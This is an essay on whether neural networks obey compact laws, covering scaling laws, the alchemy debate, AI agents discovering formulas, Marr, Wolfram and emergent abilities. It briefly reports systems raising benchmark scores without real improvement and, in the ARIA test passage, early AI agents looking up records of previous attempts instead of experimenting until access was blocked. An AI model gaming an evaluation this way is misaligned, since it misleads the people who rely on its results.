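Nguyen's answer is that AI developers have put testing in the place of understanding. Aircraft makers also test their products, but they check machines whose behaviour a well-established theory already limits. AI developers often have no such theory, so the tests must do its job as well. A benchmark (a standard set of test questions) is supposed to stand in for all the situations a system will meet, and there are several ways it can fail to:

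- The test questions may have been in the training data.
- A network may pass by a shortcut, like the image classifiers that recognised cows much better on grass than on a beach.
- Once developers optimise for a score, systems find ways to raise it without improving at the real task.
- A small change in which tasks make up the benchmark can reorder the systems.

One can object that a scaling law, unlike a benchmark, predicts the result of a training run before it happens, so everyone can see if it is wrong. Kaplan's estimate of the best model size turned out to be a poor guide for the developers who followed it, and other experimenters corrected it with more careful training runs, without having to explain the law first.

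That is a good defence of scaling laws as a planning tool, but it only covers failures that show up in the quantity being measured. Nguyen thinks that raising capabilities may need little more than good tests, whereas preventing catastrophic harm requires knowing whether a system keeps to its intended objectives outside its training conditions. Forecasting the loss does not help determine this. Ziming Liu describes using scaling laws to improve AI without understanding it as a debt, because the field will have to develop that understanding sooner or later.

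### The alchemy dispute

Machine-learning researchers had this argument in public in December 2017. Ali Rahimi of Google compared machine learning to alchemy while accepting a prize for a ten-year-old paper at the field's main conference. Rahimi said that alchemists had real achievements in metallurgy, glass and dyes, but also believed they could turn base metals into gold. In one example, which came from an engineer, a network's error rate jumped from under 25% to over 99% after the engineer's colleagues changed how a software library rounded numbers. Rahimi asked for simple experiments and theorems to show why the standard techniques worked.

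Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Facebook, called the comparison insulting and wrong. He replied that engineers had built telescopes, steam engines and aeroplanes before anyone had a theory of them. He also said that excessive respect for theory had led researchers to make the mistake of abandoning neural networks for more than ten years, because they couldn't prove that training would succeed.

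The history of batch normalisation supports both LeCun and Rahimi. The technique rescales the activity in each layer and makes training faster. Its inventors thought it helped by steadying the inputs each layer receives while earlier layers are still learning. Rahimi complained that people repeated this explanation without evidence. In 2018 Shibani Santurkar and colleagues at MIT deliberately disturbed those inputs again after the rescaling. The networks still trained well, so the explanation was wrong or at least badly incomplete. The technique didn't need a theory to be useful, as LeCun argued, but a simple experiment could expose a bad theory, as Rahimi argued.

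Gal had called for that kind of experiment two years before the dispute. Gal distinguished an ordinary negative result, which may not bear on any hypothesis, from a falsification, in which researchers derive a prediction from a theory and then try to disprove it. Gal also gave an example of theory helping researchers choose what to try. Dropout switches off random units during training to reduce overfitting. At least five groups had tried, with limited success, to adapt it to recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time. A probabilistic theory of dropout implied that the same units should stay off for the whole sequence, and Gal's preliminary tests supported this.

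The label "alchemy" was still in use when Kolter (2024) gave the keynote *Is this really science? A lukewarm defense of alchemy* at a workshop on scientific methods for understanding neural networks. Nguyen points out that medicine and neuroscience also lack complete theories, but nobody calls them alchemy. A biologist can usually tell whether a question concerns molecules, cells or organs, whereas a puzzling result in a neural network could come from single units, the interaction of layers, the training rule, the data or several of these at once.

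Hypothesis-testing still seems rarer than one might expect. The organisers of ICLR's 2026 workshop *Scientific Methods for Understanding Deep Learning (Sci4DL)* call controlled experiments that test hypotheses largely underexplored. Ziming Liu argues that the field has recorded few phenomena so far because journals and conferences want findings that hold in many settings or are very surprising, so researchers discard the rest. Liu would rather have one person publish a raw observation, a second connect it to another observation, a third unify the two and a fourth work out a theory.

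Simon and colleagues offer a more developed account, though perhaps not stronger evidence. They describe two ways to build a theory. Researchers can start from the mathematics of simple cases and work up, or they can find a regularity by experiment and then explain it. Researchers have done both parts of the second approach for neural collapse, but they have only partly explained scaling laws. Simon and colleagues don't explain how experimenters choose which quantities to study when looking for a regularity.

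### Letting AI systems do the search

If choosing quantities is mostly trial and error, machines might do it. Researchers have begun to test this with agents, which are language models that can run code and carry out many steps on their own. Haowei Lin and colleagues built an early benchmark, SLDBench, that gives agents the results of finished training runs and asks for a formula. *SLDBench v2* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a specially built agent found formulas that extrapolated better than established human ones on the benchmark's tasks.

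To make the job more realistic, Meng's group then chose 30 tasks on which a standard power law predicted badly, and ran eight agent systems on them in two settings. In the first, an agent received all the results at once. In the second, it received a list of training runs and had to choose which results to see. The list showed how much compute each result would count as using, usually the amount the original run took. The agents then had to predict the results of runs larger than those on the list. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means no better than always guessing the average, and a negative score is worse. The table gives median scores for half of the systems.

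| | All results given | Agent buys results | Share of total cost spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.73 | 0.51 | 35% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.75 | 0.26 | 8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.72 | 0.24 | 18% |
| Standard power law | 0.46 | – | – |

When given the data, the agents were good at finding formulas, and they performed about equally well. The comparison with the standard power law overstates their skill, because Meng's group picked tasks on which that law does badly. Choosing the data was much harder for the agents. Those that bought every result did about as well as those that received everything for free, so the drop in performance came from which results the agents chose to buy.

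The agents tended to choose small runs, which used less of their budget but were often alike. One agent, using DeepSeek V4 Pro, had to predict the errors of 22 groups of vision models. It bought eight results in each of four groups whose runs used little of its budget, worked out the shape of the curve, and then bought only two small-scale results in each of 14 others. It gave every group the same exponent, 0.05. Its score was −10.8, and 96% of the squared error came from the 14 groups with two results. The assumption of a shared exponent had some support, since Hestness's group had found that a better design usually doesn't change the exponent. A few larger runs would have tested the assumption, though a theory of when designs share an exponent might have made those runs unnecessary.

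The same thing happened when simple rules, rather than an agent, determined which runs to buy. Meng and colleagues fitted the standard power law to runs costing 2% of the total. Buying the cheapest runs in every group gave a median score of −1.46, and spreading the same money across cheap and expensive runs in each group raised it to about zero.

In all these tasks, people told the agents which quantity to predict and which variables to use. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) left more of these choices to the agent. It used 22 simulated worlds with unfamiliar physics, such as forces that fade unusually fast or alternate between pulling and pushing. An agent could release test particles, watch them move and revise its ideas over several rounds. To pass, it had to both predict new trajectories closely and explain the world's physics correctly.

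The best of 11 models passed about half of the worlds. The models consistently failed when the missing piece was hidden, such as an invisible kind of particle or an extra dimension. The model with the smallest prediction errors did not give the best explanations. An agent can fit a flexible formula to the visible particles without discovering that invisible ones exist.

*Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026), from the British research funding agency ARIA, describes a similar test that also had uneven results. An AI agent explored five invented worlds, each with about five rules. Using GPT-5.5, it found all five rules of the chemistry world and all but one of the causal rules in another. It found no more than three rules in each of the ecology, physics and genetics worlds with either GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.5 Flash. ARIA found that scores had risen a lot over the previous six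 months, so these limits may not last long. Early agents looked for records of previous attempts instead of experimenting, until ARIA blocked access to those records.

### What cheap search changes

The best AI system now chooses experiments better than the best human experts on a well-defined problem, at least by one measure. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave models and 24 experts the same eight research tasks, with a separate AI system to write the code. Jaffe and Sherburn compared how much computing time the models and experts needed to reach a given score. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempt on each task, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The efficiency of leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

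Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model classify 540 official submissions by originality. Most of the submissions from efficient runs combined known methods, and none contained a component new to the literature. But none of the human submissions did either, so this may reflect the tasks or the time limit more than the models. They also hid the scoring rule on four tasks, so the models had to decide for themselves what to measure. Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times the expert level. With so few tasks, the drop wasn't statistically significant, but it is in the direction one would expect if deciding what to measure is the hard part.

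Models can also provide some of the benefits of a law without stating one. Jaffe and Sherburn had them predict the results of 1,173 experiments from a description and the results so far. The best models' error was about halfway between the error from repeating the last score and the lowest error that random variation allows. A good enough predictor would make some experiments unnecessary, as a law does. But it would not show which quantities the result depends on, and we would still have to try to understand the predictor.

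Fast automated search weakens one reason to want a higher-level theory, which is that it helps researchers find the form of a law. Researchers no longer need much of that help once they have the right variables and enough data. Kepler, for example, spent years on arithmetic that an AI agent could do in minutes.

There are still three reasons to use theory. The first is that deriving a formula takes much less compute than training models. Suppose a law might depend on six hyperparameters, and an agent tries every combination of five values for each. That takes 5⁶ = 15,625 runs. If the agent knows that two of the hyperparameters matter only through their ratio, it needs 5⁵ = 3,125. Each such piece of knowledge reduces the number of runs by a factor of five, and the algebra for learning rate and batch size took only three lines.

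An agent that tries thousands of formulas will find some that fit by accident, as Titius did with a single formula. Testing their predictions on new cases rules these out, but for scaling laws the most informative new cases are the most expensive training runs. Theory gives researchers a reason to trust some formulas more than others before they pay for those runs.

The third is that these agents start with some theory, because they have learned from a literature that includes Hoffmann's formula, the usual variables and the habit of plotting them on logarithmic axes. When an agent finds a better scaling formula, it is more like Boyle testing Towneley's hypothesis than like Balmer fitting a formula to four numbers.

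Simon and colleagues consider the objection that AI will understand itself before people do, so there is no point in people building a theory. They reply that theory is already useful, that breakthroughs are more likely to come from people working with AI than from AI alone, and that human oversight of AI will need a theory people can follow. The second reply depends most on what AI can do, so a doubling time of three months makes it the least secure. Models' judgement about which questions are worth asking may be improving more slowly. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research, and measured how often they agreed with experienced researchers, who can themselves be wrong. Claude Fable 5 agreed with them 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the researchers agreed with each other an estimated 77% of the time.

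A more direct test would be to train a model only on text from before 2021 and give it complete records of many training runs, with no list of promising variables. If the model found that sharpness settles near 2/*η*, that would be good evidence that a machine can find a law of neural networks with no theory beyond textbook calculus.

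## Arguments that no compact theory exists

Any search for laws, by people or machines, assumes that there are short laws left to find. Several writers doubt this, for different reasons.

### Marr's two types of problem

Marr (1977), in *Artificial Intelligence*, divided the solution to an information-processing problem into a theory, which states what to compute and why, and an algorithm, which is a procedure for computing it. The Fourier transform, for example, splits a signal into its component frequencies. A computer can calculate it in steps and an arrangement of lenses can do it with light, but the same definition covers both. Researchers have to find the theory of a problem only once.

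Marr called problems that divide in this way Type 1. In a Type 2 problem, many processes act at once, and their interaction "is its own simplest description". Marr's leading candidate was protein folding. A protein is a chain of amino acids that usually has to fold into a particular shape before it can do its work. Marr's argument runs like this:

1. At each moment of folding, only a few of the possible interactions matter, but those few are decisive.
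2. Any simplified theory leaves some interactions out.
3. Most interactions are decisive at some stage.
4. So any simplified theory leaves out something decisive.

Astronomers can ignore Jupiter when they calculate where Mars will be next month and still get nearly the right answer. If Marr was right about proteins, a similar omission in calculating how a protein folds could give a completely different shape. But Marr proposed the third premise only as a possibility, and thought that problems fall on a spectrum between the two types.

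Marr also warned that failing to find a Type 1 theory doesn't show that none exists. The digits of π look random, yet a short formula generates all of them. In the 1970s the mathematician Gregory Chaitin proved that for any fixed set of axioms there is some length *L* such that nobody can use the axioms to prove that the shortest description of a particular string of digits is longer than *L*. So we shouldn't expect a proof that a large trained network has no short description.

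The opposite mistake is to trust a theory because it is neat. Béla Julesz proposed that people can tell two textures apart at a glance only if the textures differ in simple statistics of the brightness of single points and pairs of points. The theory fitted a lot of data, but Julesz found textures that differed in these statistics and still looked the same. Marr thought the true explanation might be an untidy set of visual processes, which the statistics merely approximated, and he suspected that English grammar was similar.

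### Protein folding after AlphaFold

In 1961 Christian Anfinsen and colleagues showed that an unfolded protein can refold on its own. *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* (Bouatta, Sorger and AlQuraishi, 2021) explains that this meant the amino acid sequence encodes the protein's shape, with some exceptions. Marr would probably not have accepted "find the shape with the lowest energy" as a Type 1 theory of folding. He did not count "take the opponent's king" as an adequate theory of how to play chess, although it defines the goal of the game.

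AlphaFold 2, a neural network from Google DeepMind, now predicts most protein shapes well. *Current structure predictors are not learning the physics of protein folding* (Outeiral, Nissley and Deane, 2022) reports scores from a contest held every two years, where 100 is a perfect match. On the hardest class of proteins, deep learning raised the average score from 52.9 in 2016 to 65.7 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 averaged 85.1 in 2020.

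AlphaFold 2's success is consistent with Marr's claim that a simplified theory of folding would fail, because the model has tens of millions of parameters and isn't a simplified theory. Marr held that the only possible virtue of a Type 2 solution is that it works. But the success doesn't confirm that folding is Type 2, because a large network can also learn a problem that has a neat theory.

AlphaFold 2 also solves only part of the problem. *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (2021) concludes that AlphaFold 2 can deduce the shape of most proteins from their sequences, given access to databases of known sequences and structures. But the system does not show the path a protein takes as it folds, or how the protein later moves and binds to other molecules.

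Outeiral's group tested whether structure predictors had learned anything about how proteins fold. They recorded the shapes that eight programs passed through on the way to an answer and compared them with laboratory data on 170 proteins. One test was to distinguish proteins that fold in a single step from those that pause at intermediate shapes. AlphaFold 2 was right about 61% of the time, compared with about 66% for a simple formula that used only the length of the chain. These programs are designed mainly to predict the final shape, so this is not much of a criticism of them, but it shows that a program can predict the result of a process without modelling the process.

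*State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold* (Roney and Ovchinnikov, 2022) gives a more optimistic account of what AlphaFold 2 has learned. The network relies on comparisons between related proteins. If two positions on the chain touch, a mutation at one tends to go with a mutation at the other, so positions that change together are probably close. The paper presents evidence that the network uses these clues to find roughly the right shape, and that it has also learned an approximate energy function that it can use to judge candidate shapes. This is compatible with Outeiral's result, because it is possible to predict a protein's final shape without knowing the route it takes to fold.

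If Roney and Ovchinnikov are right, the network contains something like a theory of which shapes are stable, spread over millions of parameters. Whether folding has a compact theory then becomes partly a question of whether anyone can write a shorter version of what the network has learned. The training process may also have regularities. *Deep learning for protein structure prediction and design* describes how separate training runs of OpenFold, an open reimplementation of AlphaFold 2, tended to go through similar stages, beginning with a one-dimensional representation of the structure.

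The success of chain length suggests a limit to Marr's argument. A Type 2 problem can still have approximate laws about some of its features. Even if no short theory gives a protein's shape, a short rule can describe something about how it folds. *FoldPAthreader* (2024) reports another such rule, that evolutionarily conserved parts of a protein tend to form first.

### Computational irreducibility

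Stephen Wolfram's argument starts from cellular automata. A cellular automaton is, in the simplest case, a row of cells that are each black (1) or white (0). All the cells change at once according to a fixed rule. Under rule 90, a cell becomes black if exactly one of its two neighbours was black. Rule 30 is slightly more complicated. A cell becomes black if its left neighbour was black and both the cell and its right neighbour were white, or if its left neighbour was white and at least one of the other two was black.

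| Step | Rule 90 | Rule 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 000010000 | 000010000 |
| 1 | 000101000 | 000111000 |
| 2 | 001000100 | 001100100 |
| 3 | 010101010 | 011011110 |
| 4 | 100000001 | 110010001 |

Rule 90 has a shortcut. Whenever the number of steps is a power of two, only the two outermost cells are black, so we know what row 1,024 looks like without computing the earlier rows. Rule 30 seems to have no such shortcut. Its middle column begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and continues to look random. Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if its outcome can't be found with much less work than running it. The evidence that rule 30 is irreducible is mainly the failure of attempts to find a shortcut, which doesn't prove that none exists.

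Wolfram, in *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024), trained some very simple systems of this kind. The first was an automaton with three colours, so its rule specifies 27 outcomes. The goal was a pattern that survives for exactly 40 steps and then dies out. Wolfram changed one outcome at a time at random and discarded any change that moved the pattern further from this goal. This method found solutions, and different sequences of random changes produced quite different ones.

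Wolfram then built rule arrays, in which every position in the grid has its own rule, much as every connection in a network has its own weight. After 50,000 random changes, one array had learned to compute a simple function whose value jumps between 0 and 1. Wolfram could find no mechanism in most of these systems. For one task, surviving for exactly 50 steps, a person could put a single copy of one rule in the right place, but the random changes normally led to a messier solution.

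Wolfram's argument has three premises:

1. Even very simple programs often behave irreducibly.
2. Training keeps whatever works, whether or not anyone could understand it, so trained systems will usually rely on irreducible processes.
3. An irreducible process has no explanation much simpler than the process itself.

Wolfram concludes that we can't expect a "general narrative explanation" of what a trained system does. He compares the system to a wall made from stones that happened to be lying around. The only explanation for the wall's particular pattern is that those stones fitted together.

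The second premise depends on how the training works. When Wolfram started from a uniform array and always made the single best change, he found a slow but orderly solution to a survival task, though the same method got stuck when the task was to learn the function. Gradient descent also follows the steepest slope, and many researchers believe that it favours simple functions, though Simon and colleagues note that nobody has made this precise except in very specific settings. Results from random changes to small grids are therefore weak evidence about what large networks contain.

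The third premise is mistaken because irreducibility limits how quickly we can get predictions from a law, but doesn't imply that there is no short law. Rule 30's complete law fits in a table of eight entries, even if using it to find the millionth row takes a million steps. Three stars that orbit each other also obey a compact law, although astronomers generally have to calculate their paths step by step.

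Averages can also be predictable when the details are not. About half of the first million cells in rule 30's middle column are black. In air, each collision multiplies a small error in a molecule's direction by a hundred or more, so an error of a millionth of a degree makes the molecule's path unpredictable after about four collisions, or less than a billionth of a second. But the pressure of a litre of air is steady, because the deviations of its about 10²² molecules almost cancel out.

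Wolfram accepts this, and argues that every irreducible system has "pockets of reducibility" that make laws of nature possible. Smooth training curves may be one such pocket. Wolfram still questions whether the predictable features are the ones people care about. For networks, the answer so far is mixed. Developers can forecast the loss, which they care about, but they also care about specific skills, and a loss forecast wouldn't have revealed that Allen-Zhu's models couldn't match people by birth year. Averaging also doesn't help when a few events decide the outcome, as Marr thought they did in protein folding.

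### Whether networks have separate levels

Nguyen's point that a puzzling result in a network could come from almost anywhere is also an argument against a compact theory. On this view, deep learning "defies effective hierarchical abstraction". A chemist can explain a reaction without mentioning quarks, because what happens inside a proton doesn't affect the reaction. In a network, several explanations often fit the same behaviour, and researchers devise many of them only after seeing the results. We can explain what people do by their beliefs and desires, without neuroscience, but Nguyen thinks that artificial systems don't readily fit such explanations.

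Simon and colleagues reply that deep learning has three levels. They compare their theory of training to physics, mechanistic interpretability (the search for working parts inside a trained network) to biology, and the study of a model's abilities, personality and goals to psychology. They add that these levels roughly match the three Marr proposed for any computing system. But naming the levels doesn't show that they are separate. Marr himself worried in 1977 that for some problems, nobody can separate the theory from the details of the program.

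Experiments can settle case by case whether a level exists, by changing the details beneath it and checking whether its laws still hold. The loss does fairly well on this test, since Kaplan's group found that changing a network's shape had little effect on the loss. Skills do worse, because designs with similar losses can differ in how well they reason. Nguyen also grants that scaling laws and the theory of infinitely wide networks predict well beyond the cases they came from, which would be surprising if everything in a network depended on everything else.

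It may be too early for researchers to have found a compact theory. Chemists worked out how elements combine about a century before anyone knew that atoms have nuclei, but they first had to discover that atoms were the right things to count.

### Whether intelligence is one thing

Even if neural networks obey laws, there may be no laws of intelligence. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) describes two positions that many researchers hold without stating them.

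| | Realists | Pluralists |
|---|---|---|
| What intelligence is | One universal computational process | Many processes with no common measure |
| How to study it | Look for the universal process | Study each kind in its own environment |
| Comparing systems | Rank them by how close they come to the ideal | Ranking is impossible or meaningless |

Many people fall in between. For example, someone may believe in a universal process but still test each ability separately, because nobody has a good universal test.

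In 2007, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a realist measure that adds up an agent's scores in every possible environment, after multiplying each score by a weight for that environment. Pluralists object that the ranking of agents depends on the weights. Suppose one animal navigates by keeping track of its own movements and scores 0.9 in the desert and 0.2 in the forest, while another uses landmarks and scores 0.5 and 0.7. If the two environments count equally, the landmark user wins by 0.60 to 0.55. If the desert counts for 80%, the other animal wins by 0.76 to 0.54. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, but how simple an environment is depends partly on the language used to describe it.

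Desert ants keep track of their own movements. Realists reply that ants and landmark users solve the same problem, planning a path under uncertainty, in different ways. Pluralists answer that only an outside observer sees a single problem. The realist reply seems better for this example. An ant that has walked 30 metres east and 40 metres north is 50 metres from home, and any creature that wants to return in a straight line without landmarks has to do an equivalent calculation. This account is a Type 1 theory in Marr's sense, and it covers both ants and ships. But it is a theory of finding the way home, and a pluralist can accept any number of such theories without accepting a theory of intelligence.

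The octopus is a harder case for realists, because much of its neural processing happens in its arms, so it isn't obvious what to count as the intelligent system. Realists can reply that a single process can be physically spread out, just as physics has universal laws even though complex things emerge from them. Pluralists object that this comparison assumes intelligence has universal building blocks, which is the point in dispute. But pluralism also has a problem. If every strategy that suits its environment counts as intelligence, then every surviving species is intelligent, and calling one intelligent no longer distinguishes it from the others.

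According to Oldenburg and colleagues, realists see scaling laws as a sign that networks are converging on a universal process, while pluralists see them as steady improvement on whatever the tests measure. Scaling laws don't really favour either side. Barkeshli's small networks learned to predict a random walk, and their loss followed power laws even though that ability isn't general intelligence.

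Pluralism is therefore a problem for laws of intelligence, but not for laws of networks. Nguyen also points out that the meaning of "intelligence" in AI shifts with context, unlike that of "mass" or "charge" in physics. But loss, learning rate and sharpness have exact definitions, so researchers can look for laws that relate them without settling what intelligence is.

### Fire and embers

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, defend the view that intelligence can be understood. On the book's website, in *Intelligence Isn’t Ineffable*, they offer four reasons:

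- People have often declared things beyond science and been wrong. In 1903 Lord Kelvin still thought that living things needed a "vital principle" beyond physics and chemistry.
- Intelligence shows regularities.
- There are clearly things left to learn about human minds. Your mother can predict your behaviour better than the best formal model of the brain can, so there must be structure in it that nobody has yet written down.
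- There has already been progress, for example on how to weigh a hypothesis's simplicity against its fit to the evidence.

The first reason is weaker than it looks, because researchers have also discovered real limits. In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no general method can determine whether an arbitrary program will ever stop.

The argument from regularity is better. Yudkowsky and Soares compare intelligence to fire, which burned in similar ways in many places long before anyone understood it. This regularity was a clue that there was something to understand. Bees' brains are specialised for hives, but humans designed nuclear reactors with much the same brains that their ancestors used to make stone handaxes. Those brains can't have evolved specifically to design reactors, so the abilities that did evolve must work for many tasks.

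This is good evidence of a common mechanism, at least in humans, but it doesn't show that the mechanism is simple. Human brains also share a recent ancestry, so their common features may be specific to our species. The argument would be stronger if very different systems solved many problems in the same way. The partial agreement between vision models and language models is some evidence of this, but both kinds of model learned from data that people produced.

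Yudkowsky and Soares concede that a large language model may have no complete short description, because the same behaviour could arise in a thousand different places inside it. They think intelligence could still be understood, just as chemists understand fire even though nobody will ever predict which fragment of a burning log becomes the first ember to float away. They are more confident about a theory of intelligence than about a theory of any particular network, which is nearly the reverse of the position that pluralism leaves open.

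### Why physics is simple

In *Why is AI hard and Physics simple?*, Roberts (2021) explains what a subject needs to have a compact theory. In the most general theory of 100 tiny magnets that can affect one another, any group of magnets can have its own interaction, with its own strength to measure. Physicists make the theory manageable by ruling out most of these interactions.

| Assumption | Strengths to measure |
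|---|---|
| Any group of magnets can interact | About 10³⁰ |
| Only pairs interact | 4,950 |
| The magnets form a line, and only neighbours interact | 99 |
| All neighbouring pairs interact equally strongly | 1 |

The first theory is useless because measuring all its strengths would take about as many experiments as anyone could ever do, leaving nothing to predict. The last theory needs one measurement and then predicts everything else. Roberts calls this property sparsity, meaning that a theory describes far more experiments than it has parameters.

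Learning also requires structure. Nine black-and-white pixels can form 2⁹ = 512 images, and there are 2⁵¹², or about 10¹⁵⁴, ways to sort these into two classes. If every way were equally likely, knowing the classes of some images would not help a learner predict the rest. Networks do generalise, so the problems they solve must have structure, and Roberts hopes that physicists can find a sparse description of it. However, something can have structure without having a short description, as with a dictionary, which is far from random but can't be compressed into a page.

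Roberts's own attempt describes how a network's outputs on different examples are related, across all its possible random starting values. In general, every group of examples could need its own number, which for 1,000 examples means 2¹⁰⁰⁰ numbers. In an infinitely wide network of the lazy kind, whose features don't change during training, only pairs matter, so about 500,000 numbers are enough. The first correction for finite width lets the features change, but it adds interactions between groups of four examples, of which there are about 41 billion. A narrower network therefore needs a more complicated description, even though it has fewer parameters.

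The size of this correction depends on the ratio of depth to width. Roberts argues that the ratio should be small, so that signals don't grow or fade uncontrollably, but not zero, so that the network can learn features. GPT-3, with 96 layers and a width of 12,288, has a ratio of 0.008. But Roberts analysed much simpler networks. Also, in the rich regime, features can change even in an infinitely wide network if the other quantities scale in the right way.

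Forty-one billion numbers for 1,000 examples is a small count only when compared with 2¹⁰⁰⁰. Limiting the size of the groups corresponds to the second row of the table. Physics became so simple because of the next two steps, in which only neighbours interact and every place is alike. A general set of training examples has no equivalent of these steps.

Text does have something close, since the average correlation between two words depends mainly on how far apart they are, not on where they appear in the text, and it fades with distance. Cagnetta's theory uses these facts to reduce billions of words to two measured numbers, *β* and *γ*, from which it calculates an exponent.

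## Whether laws found today will hold for later systems

All the regularities described so far come from networks that already exist. Developers and regulators also need to know about networks that nobody has trained yet, which may be much larger or work differently. A law helps them with this only if it holds for those networks too, and they can't tell from a fitted formula alone where it stops holding.

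### Where a formula stops working

Suppose someone measures a quantity once a year, from year 0 to year 5, and finds that it roughly doubles each time. The formula 2^*t* fits, where *t* is the year. So does

2^*t* / (1 + 2^*t*/1,000),

a logistic curve, which starts out like the first formula but levels off at 1,000.

| Year | Doubling | Levelling off |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 8 | 7.9 |
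| 5 (last measurement) | 32 | 31.0 |
| 8 | 256 | 204 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 970 |

Up to year 5 the formulas differ by at most about 3%, so measurements with errors of 5% can't distinguish them. By year 15 they differ by a factor of 34. A ceiling of 10,000 would also fit the measurements, and would give about 7,700 in year 15. The error bars on a fit are little help, because researchers normally calculate them by assuming that the formula has the right form.

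Hooke's law is different because its derivation also shows where it fails. The full force was −*kx* − 3*cx*², so the neglected term is 3*cx*/*k* times as large as the linear term. If *k* is 300 newtons per metre and *c* is 100 newtons per square metre, the law is off by 1% at a stretch of 1 centimetre and by 10% at 10 centimetres. An engineer who knows the spring's energy curve can work this out without stretching the spring that far.

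A few regularities in networks also come with a theory that predicts how they will change under new conditions. The calculation behind the edge of stability gives a new threshold when developers add momentum. Cagnetta's theory implies that WikiText's data exponent changes at longer contexts, which extending the earlier part of the loss curve would not predict.

Even when the range in which a law holds is derived from a theory, that range depends on the theory being right. Newton's mechanics fails near the speed of light, but this limit can't be derived from its equations. Before Einstein, the main hints were small anomalies, such as a drift in Mercury's orbit that was 43 seconds of arc per century larger than astronomers could explain.

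Researchers can also misjudge where a law stops holding. Many had concluded that scaling laws are unreliable in small models, but *Small-Scale Experiments* attributes most of the problem to poor tuning. The researchers fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters, then checked the predictions on models with up to 268 million. When they tried 4 combinations of hyperparameters at each size, they saw no law. With 64, the law was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate.

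Larger models were easier to tune. The share of combinations of settings that came close to the best loss rose from 7.9% at 4 million parameters to 28.1% at 134 million. So a law can be easier to see in later systems than in the small ones where researchers look for it, though the paper warns that small errors compound when the loss is extrapolated.

### Emergent abilities

A good forecast of a model's loss is not enough to predict what the model will be able to do. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues drew attention to "emergent abilities", which appear in larger models but not in smaller ones. On some tasks, models did no better than guessing until they reached a certain size, and then scores rose sharply. Nobody could have predicted the rise by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives multi-step reasoning and some coding tasks as examples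 of such abilities.

Wei's group noted that many abilities instead improve smoothly, some get worse with size, and others never rise above chance in any model, according to *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025). The definition depends on which models people test, because developers who trained only large models would never see an ability appear.

In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that the jumps might come from how the answers were scored. Suppose a correct answer is ten tokens long and a model gets no credit unless every token is right. If its errors are independent, the chance of a perfect answer is the chance of getting any one token right, raised to the tenth power.

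| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of a perfect answer |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |

One measure of performance could rise steadily with model size while another stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply. When Schaeffer's group switched to smoother measures, the apparent jumps disappeared.

This explains how a jump can happen without any sudden change in the model, but the jump can still matter. A program with one wrong line may be useless, so users often care about the right column. A forecaster can extrapolate the smooth measure and then convert the result, but only for abilities with a smooth measure that someone has thought to track. Later work also found tasks where changing the measure didn't remove the jump.

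The word "emergent" has added to the confusion. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) points out that some researchers use it for any ability that developers didn't explicitly train for, whether or not it appeared suddenly.

### How often task performance is predictable

The dispute was mostly about whether jumps are real, but Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, asked how common predictable tasks are. They took results on 46 tasks from an earlier study and checked whether scores improved smoothly as the loss fell. Scores did so on only 18 tasks (39%). On the other 28, scores got worse, rose and fell, jumped, followed no trend or were too noisy to judge.

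Ten of the tasks also appeared in a second project with somewhat different models and question formats, and three of them showed different trends there. On a test of common-sense questions, scores rose and fell in one project and followed a clean curve in the other. In another case, a reading test seemed to have no trend only because the models' losses covered too narrow a range. Lourie and colleagues think better techniques may make more tasks predictable, so the 39% figure reflects current practice and could rise.

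Later studies did better by giving up the single formula. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* trained a network to predict a model's future accuracy from its past accuracy and its losses on individual tokens. Across 66 tasks, the network's average error was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for logistic curves, and it also worked on model families it had not been trained on. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) replaced the general loss with measures based on expert solutions to each task. It fitted curves to the first 80,000 steps of a training run and predicted accuracy on ten benchmarks at step 1.4 million. These measures usually predicted accuracy better than loss or computation did, and otherwise came close.

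Both results suggest that abilities are more predictable than the 39% figure implies. But the second study forecasts the later stages of one model's training, which is easier than forecasting a new model. And a network that predicts accuracy has no stated range, so users can find its limits only by testing it.

A more general law may link loss to ability. *Small-Scale Experiments* relies on a 2025 finding by Prasanna Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models trained on the same data have the same abilities whenever they have the same loss, even if they differ in size, design or hyperparameters. If so, developers could learn what a new design can do from an older model with the same loss, but they couldn't use the law to predict abilities at a loss that no model has reached. The law probably has exceptions, because Allen-Zhu found that one family of designs can reach a low loss by memorising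 and still reason poorly.

### A trend in the length of tasks

People who want to forecast AI in general, rather than one model, often use trends over calendar time. The best known comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the method has three steps:

1. Estimate how long each task takes a skilled person, usually by paying professionals to do it.
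2. Run an AI system on all the tasks, and fit a curve to show how its chance of success falls as the tasks get longer.
3. Find the length at which that chance is 50%. This is the system's time horizon.

A time horizon of two hours therefore measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the system works on them. Most of the tasks involve software, and the system usually finishes them much faster than a person would.

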